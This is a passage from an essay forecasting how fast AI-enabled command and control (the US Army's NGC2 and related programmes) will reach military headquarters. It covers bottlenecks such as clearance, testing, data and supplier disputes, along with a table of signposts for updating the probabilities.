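Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar view by looking at AI today. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects on society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They go on to ask whether trials could be faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI's spread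 lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous, largely because of safety.

Applied to an army headquarters, their approach means looking for the slowest step. Better AI models would do little about several of the candidates:

- **Security clearance.** Plans for a battle are secret, and software and the people who maintain it need approval before they can touch secret networks. Britain's £740 million also has to pay for a secret cloud that the whole of defence can use.
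- **Testing.** Commanders need to know how the software behaves when the enemy jams its links or feeds it false reports, and a successful demonstration in an office says little about that.
- **Data.** Software can only combine reports that it can read. In December 2025 the Army was still asking companies to comment on a draft design for NGC2's data, according to the US Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. A colonel quoted there described data and access to soldiers as what the Army has to offer industry.
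- **Disputes with suppliers.** A quarrel like the Pentagon's with Anthropic could force the Army to replace a model. If that cost I Corps six months, it would need 18 months instead of 12 and would miss the end of 2027.

Commercial AI gives armed forces a faster start but leaves them exposed to decisions they don't control. The exposure is greatest for countries that buy their models from abroad. Ding and Dafoe's study includes an older case of this kind of dependence. Russia's electrical industry relied on foreign companies for critical parts, and the First World War cut off the imports.

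Together, these obstacles make the middle estimate more plausible than the optimistic one. Software that runs on existing computers is an exception to the pattern, so the forecast for the broad reading of the order is 85%, but NGC2 also needs new equipment and a new way of working.

### Forecasting what an army will need

An accurate forecast of delivery doesn't show whether an army is buying the right thing. In *Betting on blue*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Ben Connable (2026) argues that sound purchasing needs a forecasting method grounded in evidence and data from real wars, and that both the methods and the data for land warfare are inadequate. He warns that without them NATO may not buy what it needs, even against Russia. Connable, who directs the non-profit Battle Research Group, says better data and methods are already available and points to his Ground Combat Database, which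 lets analysts compare many battles over time.

Connable has an interest in promoting a database he works on, but the gap he describes is real. The case for AI in headquarters rests on the assumption that faster decisions win battles, and a collection of past battles could show how often the side that decided faster won. Planners would learn less from it about AI itself, since few battles so far have involved AI, and it can't help much with delivery dates. The equivalent for delivery dates would be a complete list of past military programmes with their promised and actual dates, and no public list of that kind exists.

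### Signs that should change the forecast

A forecast made in December 2026 should change as news arrives. The first test comes within weeks, because as of June the Army aimed to link two divisions through NGC2 by the end of 2026 (Williams (2026), in *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year’s end*).

| Sign | When to look | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Two divisions exchange data and orders through NGC2 | January 2027 | At least five headquarters: 40% rises to 50%, or falls to 30% if they don't |
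| Congress provides most of the $904 million | April 2027 | At least three: 75% rises to 85%, or falls to 55% |
| III Armored Corps receives the data and application layers | July 2027 | At least ten: 10% rises to 30%, or falls to 5% |
| I Corps has all four layers | 30 September 2027 | At least three: close to certain |
| Units hand in their old network and run two exercises in a row on NGC2 | Throughout 2027 | Routine use: 35% rises to about 60% |
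| A main supplier leaves or the government excludes it | Any time | Every fielding estimate falls, by about a third |
| Officials begin to count Maven as "AI-driven command and control" | Any time | Declared success: 60% rises to 85%; fielding estimates stay the same |

The updated forecasts for each sign, weighted by the probability of each outcome, have to average to the present forecast. If the two divisions are as likely as not to link up on time, updated forecasts of 50% and 30% average to the starting figure of 40%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate whichever outcome occurred should raise it now.

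Contracts and demonstrations deserve little weight. The Army has already signed large contracts and declared NGC2 ready, but many earlier programmes reached that stage and then ran late. The withdrawal of the old network is a better indicator, because a headquarters that gives up its old equipment has to rely on the new. The Army began fielding the old network in 2004 and has only just started to take it back.
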